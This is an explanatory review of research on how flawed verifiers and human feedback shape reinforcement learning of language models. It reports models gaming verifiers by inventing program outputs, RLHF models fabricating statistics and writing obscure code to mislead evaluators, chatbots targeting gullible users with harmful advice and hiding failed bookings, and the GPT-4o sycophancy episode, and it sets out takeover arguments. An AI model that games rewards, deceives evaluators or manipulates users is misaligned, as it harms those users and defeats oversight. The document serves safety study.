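|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | Delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
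| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting damage, because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, though later than usual.

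Systematic false positives have the opposite effect on the error rate. As the policy produces the trigger more often, the false-positive rate rises and J falls. Once the verifier accepts every output, J is zero and learning stops. An auditor could not have predicted this from the J measured at the start.

The two trigger words had different effects because only "python" changed how the models did the arithmetic. With "Certainly", a model began its answer with the word and then worked as usual. With "python", it wrote a short program that it had no way to run and made up the output. In one example it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The verifier approved, so training made the models more likely to invent outputs and less likely to do the arithmetic step by step.

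### Which triggers spread

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means these outputs are better than average.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any output containing a certain three-word phrase. Four of these phrases illustrate the pattern:

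| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

With the first phrase, the model ended up repeating its instructions, which contained the phrase, instead of answering. The second phrase is part of a normal way to explain addition, so the model kept doing sums correctly but stopped improving once the verifier accepted nearly everything.

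The phrase "Let me verify" guaranteed a reward but did no harm. It was fairly uncommon and appeared more often in wrong answers, so the model used it less as it learned to answer correctly. "Add the first" was just as uncommon but occurred mostly in correct answers, and it spread with them until most outputs contained it. Progress then stopped. Moya and colleagues' growth condition likewise predicts that rare errors spread mainly when the changes that favour correct answers also favour the error.

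These results support the optimists, since the rare triggers that faded were the ones tied to bad answers, and the ones that spread caused a plateau instead of a collapse. But they are a limited test of rarity, because the researchers chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, far more often than an exploit that the base policy uses once in 10,000 attempts. The model also solved enough problems from the start for correct answers to compete with the trigger. On the hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where correct answers were scarcer, exploits that started in less than 1% of outputs could spread.

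How reliably an exploit works also matters. When the word "python" got a wrong answer accepted only 80% of the time, OLMo learned slowly but did not collapse, and Qwen got worse at first and then partly recovered. At 50%, a wrong answer containing the word received half the average reward of a correct one, and neither model exploited it. When the verifier instead accepted any answer of a certain length, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, apparently because the models had trouble controlling length.

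The starting policy can change the outcome too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during the experiment, so that error had no effect on it. But the same model collapsed with most versions of the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers. It could already produce such answers easily, so the reward did little to push it toward exact ones.

A verifier with a lower error rate can do more damage than one with a higher rate. The researchers took the verifier that accepted wrong answers on either side of the correct value and limited its errors to one side. This halved the range it accepted and lowered its initial false-positive rate, but both models did worse, especially OLMo. Training probably pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

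### Occasional checks by a perfect verifier

A developer might be able to use a much better verifier for a small part of training. Egashira and colleagues simulated this by switching to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. With the errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to keep progress from stalling, though it was still delayed. With "python", the model still collapsed at that rate, only slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step.

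In most cases the perfect verifier did not eliminate the trigger. The models learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and produced no learning signal, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. This worked because an answer can easily contain both "Certainly" and correct arithmetic. If an exploit replaced the task, as a table of expected answers does, the policy would have to give up the exploit to satisfy the better verifier.

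The main outcomes were the same across three random seeds and in a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers planted errors that were unusually simple and easy to trigger, so these experiments show what systematic errors can do, but not how often real errors have these effects.

### Errors in a real test suite

The strongest evidence for the optimistic side comes from an experiment with errors that were not deliberately introduced. In an audit of coding tests, Rajan had proposed training models on flawed tests and on repaired ones, then comparing the results. Zhang ran an experiment of this kind and preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the method and the criteria for success before seeing the data.

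Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks in two groups of five runs, each 400 steps long. One group used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both groups had the same settings and random seeds, so the only planned difference was which tests determined the reward. Zhang then scored every model with extra tests on 292 tasks it had not trained on.

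The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but this made little difference to what the models learned. On the new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points from using the original tests would be acceptable. That margin is fairly wide, because training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. Even a loss of 0.75 points, just outside the confidence interval, would be a sizeable part of that gain.

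Accepted errors were also about as common at the end of training as at the start. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.6% to be wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

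It is surprising that the errors did not grow, because training had plenty of opportunity to reinforce them. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every program that passed was a false positive, so the whole positive push went to programs that the extra tests rejected. Zhang's exploratory analysis suggests some reasons why this had so little effect:

- Where correct programs also passed, the errors had no advantage over them.
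- The wrong programs varied. In the largest recurring source of errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so training was not converging on one of them.
- Untrained models already made the same mistakes. For nine of eleven recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'.

Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. This fits the growth condition, but fits the theory of J less neatly. A test suite that is right most of the time has a positive J, so the theory predicts that wrong outputs should gradually disappear. In these runs, however, false positives kept roughly the same share of the rewards. The average J can be positive even though J is close to zero on tasks where the tests accept nearly every wrong program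 the model tends to write.

Two other small models gave similar results. The share of accepted errors fell slightly in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and stayed flat in Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang then trained new copies of both for 800 steps, with three runs per condition, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly convincing, because the experiment would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weaker, because the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run 63% of the time.

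Training without the extra tests may still slightly hurt performance on particular kinds of task. On 47 new tasks whose original tests were also weak, the Qwen models trained with the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher, compared with 0.03 points higher on the other new MBPP tasks. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five tasks accounted for most of the difference, and the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern.

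The tasks were also short, the models were small, and the longer runs reused the same 250 training tasks. The experiment shows that, at least under these conditions, a real test suite can accept a substantial number of wrong programs without training making them more common.

### Predicting where reward will leak

Zhang also showed that developers can find many of these errors cheaply before training. The method, a static audit, has three steps:

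- Draw 16 programs for each task from the untrained model.
- Run both the original tests and the extra tests on every program.
- Calculate the task's leakiness, which is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones.

During training, the original tests rewarded more false positives on leakier tasks. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it hardly changed when Zhang controlled for task difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model. On tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The errors were so concentrated that repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the errors.

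The audit worked because training hardly changed the kinds of error that the policy made. It would be less useful for an exploit that the untrained model almost never uses. Even for ordinary bugs, 16 samples missed false positives on 74 tasks. Programs written during training revealed them, although they added little to the total. The audit also predicts only where wrong programs will receive reward, not how much this will harm the policy.

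### Reconciling the results

These studies seem to disagree about whether verifier errors matter. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that most of the disagreement disappears when you separate the kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger can cause a plateau or a collapse, as happened with some AI judges in the previous section. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit gradually lower the policy's accuracy or have a limited effect, as in Zhang's experiment.

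For example, the title of Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) appears to contradict Plesner and colleagues. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores on five maths tests by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. Unlike random reversals, which favour no particular mistake, such a key rewards the same plausible mistake every time the question comes up, and the model already tends to make that mistake.

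Training settings explain some of the other differences. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They used a fixed amount of training, which limited the time noisy runs had to catch up, and a KL penalty, which could hold those runs below the clean result. They also removed clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

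Random errors can also do damage that a test of the trained skill would miss. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a noisy maths verifier, and the model's score on a set of general science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

A verifier's overall accuracy still helps predict the result of training. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, AI judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But replacing a simple rule with a far more accurate answer checker improved another policy by only 0.8 points.

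### How far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

The reliance on Qwen is a problem because some Qwen models improve at maths even when the reward contains no information. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the improvement cannot have come from learning which answers were right. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that methods that improved Qwen2.5 with noisy or random rewards failed to transfer to Llama or OLMo models.

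Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may strengthen a useful way of reasoning that the model already had, or the model may have seen the test questions in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Either explanation would make a verifier's errors look less harmful than they are. Lv and colleagues' result with 40% of rewards reversed may understate the harm for the same reason, because it also comes from a Qwen2.5 model tested on MATH-500.

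The other main experiments are less exposed to it. Egashira and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and also trained OLMo models, while Zhang compared two sets of tests on the same tasks in three model families. Neither studied AI agents that work through long tasks with many tools. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers for such agents but no studies of how those verifiers' errors affect training.

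## What happens when the evaluators are people?

A fixed test suite makes the same mistake every time it runs on the same program, but people are less consistent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between one experienced programmer's verdicts on code and another's.

Some human mistakes are personal quirks, but others come from limits that most people share. Evaluators short of time look for familiar warning signs instead of checking everything. Evaluators also lack information, such as whether a chatbot made the booking it says it made, and they tend to like answers that agree with them.

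Pooling many people's verdicts cancels much of the effect of individual quirks, just as long training averages out a verifier's random errors, but the mistakes people share remain. Quirks can still do harm if the policy has information about the person it is talking to, because it can then give each person whatever that person wrongly rewards. A policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its output, but a chatbot may have a lot of information about its user.

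### People with three to ten minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF made models better at their tasks or only better at convincing people. One task used questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used difficult programming problems from APPS. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

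The training rewards came from reward models and program tests, not from these evaluators. One question-answering policy trained on a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming policy earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

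| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means the wrong outputs became more convincing. However, people already accepted 30% to 47% of wrong outputs before RLHF. The experiment therefore tests whether training can make common human mistakes more common, and provides little evidence about rare ones.

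Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Evaluators also spent about as much time on each output as before. When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, accuracy improved and the false-positive rate rose much less.

### How the outputs misled people

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the version trained with RLHF did so more convincingly. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easier to notice. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and their flaws were harder to spot.

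In programming, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the policy had never seen those tests. They contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The code was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, yet its evaluator judged it correct. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

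People's verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49). This fits Yudkowsky's claim that raters make regular, predictable errors. A policy that learned to satisfy a crude imitation of human checking also became better at passing real people's checks.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than chance. A similar method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

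### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which according to GPT-4o was too little to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. The policy could therefore learn to argue plausibly but could hardly learn to answer correctly. In the previous section's terms, J was probably close to zero.

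Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. Using the original code, they also saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly, and the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, and improved the prompts. Accuracy rose from about 49%, no better than guessing, to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result.

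Wen's team replied that the limits, which the paper had not mentioned, were deliberate and realistic, since people with little time cannot check a long passage either. This is a reasonable defence of a reward model that receives too little text, but a weaker defence of a policy that has no access to the text it must answer questions about.

The critique weakens only part of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy. In programming, the training code cut off the problem description in about 35% of cases, so the policy usually received the whole task. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The trained models did mislead people, but it is doubtful that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, at least in question answering. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates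 an incentive to mislead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. RLHF raised the share of responses with the evaluator's top rating to more than 80%, but also made misleading language more frequent. On political questions, for example, the model used more vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric.

### When few users can be manipulated

Developers can also use feedback from a chatbot's users, such as thumbs-up clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when only a few users reward harmful answers. Micah Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen's experiment.

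The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the highest-rated 1/16 of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated 1/16 as bad ones.

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win a good rating. The model started out almost entirely harmless, apart from some bad advice, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use and theft, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and leave out the dangers of things users were considering, such as skipping their medication. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

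The researchers then made only 2% of users gameable in conversations that resembled therapy. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and everyone else as independent. The model learned to give harmful advice to the gameable users and treated the others properly. In one pair of test conversations, a man said he had lost his temper with his staff and his wife. When his profile described him as independent, the model suggested looking for the causes of his anger, but when it described him as gullible, the model told him that his wife should be more submissive.

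A mistake that affects 2% of prompts can therefore determine how the policy responds to those prompts. Users in the other 98% would have rated the harmful advice badly, but their ratings don't prevent it once the policy can tell the two groups apart.

How well the chatbot can tell gameable users from others matters a great deal. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point of reward with a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. Giving that answer raises expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The profiles provided such a clue, and a real chatbot that remembers past conversations might find one too.

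Williams and colleagues also tested other clues, but half of the users in those tests were gameable, so a much weaker clue would have been enough. The model learned to target people whose profiles mentioned the colour red. When users' first messages were identical and only their later replies could reveal who was gameable, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. If only 2% of users were gameable, roughly 93% of the people picked out by a clue of that quality would not be gameable, and targeting the people it picked out would not be worthwhile under the assumption above.

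### Safeguards that helped or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The examples improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

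Models that had become harmful often scored about the same on these tests as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from the original. The tests did not include the kinds of users that the models had learned to target.

Filtering worked better. GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

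The filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When a booking tool failed, for example, the model told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The researchers had told the filter that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but the filter still let many such replies through.

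### What simulated users can show

The gameable users were language models that the researchers had instructed to react in certain ways. The experiment shows that training can find and single out such users, but not how many real people would reward the same answers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. They did not use real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cited Wen's human study as support, but the critique has since weakened that support.

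Simulated users also differ from real ones in ordinary tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in customer-service conversations. The simulators were too cooperative and gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users overestimated AI agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones.

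Neither comparison involved manipulation, so they do not show whether Williams and colleagues overestimated the danger. An overly generous simulator might reward bad answers a real person would reject, but it might also fail to reproduce the loneliness or distress that makes some people easy to manipulate.

### How much real people like agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to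 say it gave the most useful advice.

People's preference for agreeable replies has limits. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's ratings rose as replies moved from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the flattery became obvious. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that an ordinary AI model had the highest average satisfaction and trust scores, above versions instructed to be sycophantic. The ordinary model scored 4.41 for satisfaction, compared with 3.76 for a version instructed to be objective.

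Training on approval might therefore favour mild agreement over blatant flattery. That would limit the damage but also make the mistake harder to notice. Some people may enjoy heavy flattery even if evaluators on average do not, and if a policy could recognize those people, training would reward it for flattering them.

### Training on real users' approval

Meta tested this kind of training on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict which replies users would give a heart emoji. Most users had no influence on this signal, because only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, and the hearts clustered in areas such as personal writing and conversations where people bonded with the AI.

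The reward model worked well on ordinary policies. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained policies on a mixture of this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Both policies became more cheerful but scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

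When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the model began adding repetitive farewells that sent love to the user. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. Training included a KL penalty, but such penalties do little to discourage text as common as a goodbye.

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week,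 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. A small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

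OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its explanation was preliminary and covered several changes made at once, so the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even when users' ratings looked good.

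## Does rewarding occasional mistakes teach a model to fool its evaluator?

A chatbot that flatters people because they reward flattery has learned a bad habit, which its developer can try to train away. Pessimists worry that a model rewarded for many such mistakes may learn a broader lesson, to win approval by whatever means work, and may then deceive its evaluator in ways that training never rewarded.

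### The pessimistic argument

Yudkowsky, Cotra and Davis have each written out parts of this argument. Put together, it has four premises:

- Evaluators make mistakes that a model can predict.
- On some tasks, a model earns more by predicting the verdict than by doing the task.
- Training finds whatever earns more.
- What the model learns in this way carries over to new situations.

Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described an early example in OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched short videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the better of each pair, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People judge depth poorly from a single camera, so the mistake was predictable. The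 researchers fixed the problem by adding lines that made depth easier to judge.

This policy was trained from scratch and had learned nothing about people. Training reinforced a movement that happened to win approval. The example shows that training can find a predictable evaluator mistake, but not that a policy rewarded because of one will learn to deceive people in general.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky applies the argument to an extreme case. He expects that a model that perfectly learned how people assign rewards, and perfectly maximized those rewards, would kill those people, because it could also get high rewards by deceiving or replacing them. Real models learn imperfectly and their training stops early, so we can't conclude from this case how a particular language model will behave.

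Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), describes a scenario in which an ordinary company trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks until Alex can do scientific research on its own. By then, Alex understands how its training works and how its evaluators think. Cotra imagines the medieval Catholic Church training such a model. If the model discovered that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would get more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. Present-day evaluators presumably have false beliefs too, and they tend to undervalue protection against rare disasters.

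Cotra argues that the developer would have to remove every training situation in which Alex could see that deception earns more reward, just for honesty to do as well as playing the training game. If a few remain, the strategy that earns the most reward is to play the game and keep looking for them. The usual remedies, such as hiring more careful evaluators, would change which deceptions are rewarded without making honesty the best strategy. Cotra assumes that the company takes only basic precautions, and considers takeover likely, but not certain, under that assumption.

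### When fooling the evaluator earns more

Fooling the evaluator increases a model's reward only when honest work would score lower, and many evaluator mistakes don't create that situation. For example, if the tests accept both a correct sorting program and one that deletes repeated numbers, a policy that can write the correct program gets no extra reward for writing the other.

| Situation | Average reward for honest work | Reward for fooling | Gain from fooling |
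|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong program, and the policy can always write a correct one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tests accept a wrong program, and the policy succeeds honestly once in ten attempts | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The evaluator believes something false and rejects the truth | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An evaluator's false-positive rate can therefore overstate the incentive to deceive, which may help explain why wrong programs did not spread in Zhang's experiment. Better training on the task can remove the incentive in the second row, because the policy learns to succeed honestly, but not the incentive in the last row, which is the kind in Cotra's Church example.

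### Can unrelated mistakes teach one lesson?

Optimists can accept that fooling the evaluator sometimes earns reward but doubt that it teaches the model anything general. For example, one evaluator might give too much credit for citations, another might mark answers down for being long, and a test suite might have no test for empty lists. A model rewarded for exploiting all three flaws might learn only three separate tricks.

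Cotra's *Appendices* to the essay consider a version of this objection, in which people with different knowledge and biases give the feedback and their errors cancel out. Cotra accepts that a model that can't predict who will judge its output may often behave more honestly. But the model could pick up clues about the evaluator, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone. Cotra also thinks variety could make matters worse, because when tasks differ widely and many are tricky, a model may earn more reward by predicting what will be rewarded each time than by following a fixed rule such as being helpful.

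In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimist, Simplicia, cites experiments showing that neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that no single wrong label is as common as the right one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings should then cause a catastrophe and not just a small loss of performance. The dialogue ends before the pessimist, Doomimir, presents evidence in reply.

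Simple arithmetic explains much of the digit result. If twenty random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets two. The one reliable label gives the correct digit a third, so a network that learns the most common label will be right. But if most people misread a certain style of 1 as a 7, a network trained on their labels will learn to call it a 7. An evaluator with an overall error rate of 1% can still be wrong every time on one kind of prompt, where the correct answer is never in the majority.

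Pessimists can also argue that on prompts where the evaluator is right, a model that tries to do the task and a model that tries to win approval may write the same outputs and earn the same rewards. The developer then can't tell from those prompts which of the two they are training. The rewards differ only on prompts where the evaluator makes a mistake, and there the model that seeks approval earns more.

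A small number of such prompts can be enough. In an example from the dialogue, a policy was trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the policy still went to the edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to teach the policy to go to the coin. Simplicia uses this example to show that developers can fix such problems with few changes to the training data, but it also suggests that a couple of percent of misjudged prompts could teach a model the wrong behavior.

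The mistakes would have to favour seeking approval over every other explanation, though, and a model could instead learn to do the task and remember a list of exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that each exception takes 20 bits to describe, and that describing what evaluators approve takes 200 bits more than describing the task. The general rule is then shorter than the list once there are more than ten kinds of mistake. On this view, variety protects a model only while the kinds of mistake are few or the model cannot predict them. But training modifies a network's existing computations rather than simply picking the shortest rule, so the outcome also depends on what the network was computing when it earned the reward.

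### Does a model come to want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objects that training with reward does not normally produce a model whose goal is reward. Turner calls a model a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. A model can earn a lot of reward in training without being a reward optimizer.

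Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot succeeds, its network is probably processing the rubbish, its arm and the bin. The reward strengthens those computations, so the robot becomes more likely to pick up rubbish. It does not strengthen any thought about the button unless such a thought helped to produce the action. If the robot later worked out what the button does, it would have no particular reason to seize it. (Quintin Pope remarks in a footnote that the robot might still want control of the button to protect its existing goals from change.)

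One reply is that training selects for reward, so it must eventually produce models that pursue reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, selecting for reward also selects for putting rubbish in the bin. This answer is weaker when the evaluator makes mistakes, because reward then no longer always matches task completion. A model that pursues only the task loses some reward on the prompts where the evaluator errs, and training pushes against it there.

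Like Turner, Yudkowsky argues in another item of *AGI Ruin* that training hard on an exact objective does not make a model pursue that objective, just as evolution selected people for having descendants but did not make that their only goal. He concludes that developers cannot control what goal a model ends up with, whereas Turner concludes that they should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize and use rewards to strengthen the ways of thinking they want.

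Turner's account also implies that the effect of rewarding a mistake can depend on why the model made it. If a model gives a false answer out of ignorance and people reward it, training may strengthen its overconfidence. If the model knows the truth but works out what the evaluator wants to hear, training strengthens that reasoning, which the model could use on many other prompts. Most of the wrong programs that Zhang studied were sincere attempts, so Turner's account would not predict that rewarding them teaches a model to deceive.

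The essay covers common training algorithms that adjust a policy directly, and Turner says it does not analyse what changes when the policy starts as a pretrained language model. Turner also concedes to Cotra that if a model trains on a wide range of tasks, each task strengthens its own skills only occasionally, while thinking about reward could be useful on all of them. Turner still expects a concern for reward to be secondary, because the skills for particular tasks develop first.

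Cotra thinks it is risky to assume that deep learning will be powerful enough to produce a model that can transform science, yet too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more reward than honesty.

### What pretraining makes easy to learn

In *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope argue that language models might tend toward honesty anyway. Almost everyone in a society understands its basic values, so these must be simple enough for children to learn in a few years. They also appear throughout written text, so a language model should learn them early in pretraining, before it is able to deceive anyone about anything difficult. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the model's existing understanding of what it is asked to do.

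Simplicia makes a related argument from arithmetic. Researchers trained small networks on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 7 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock makes 1. The networks learned to represent numbers as points on a circle and then got the remaining sums right. Countless other rules would have fitted the training sums, but the networks learned the intended one. Doomimir replies that arithmetic, unlike goodness, has a single consistent solution.

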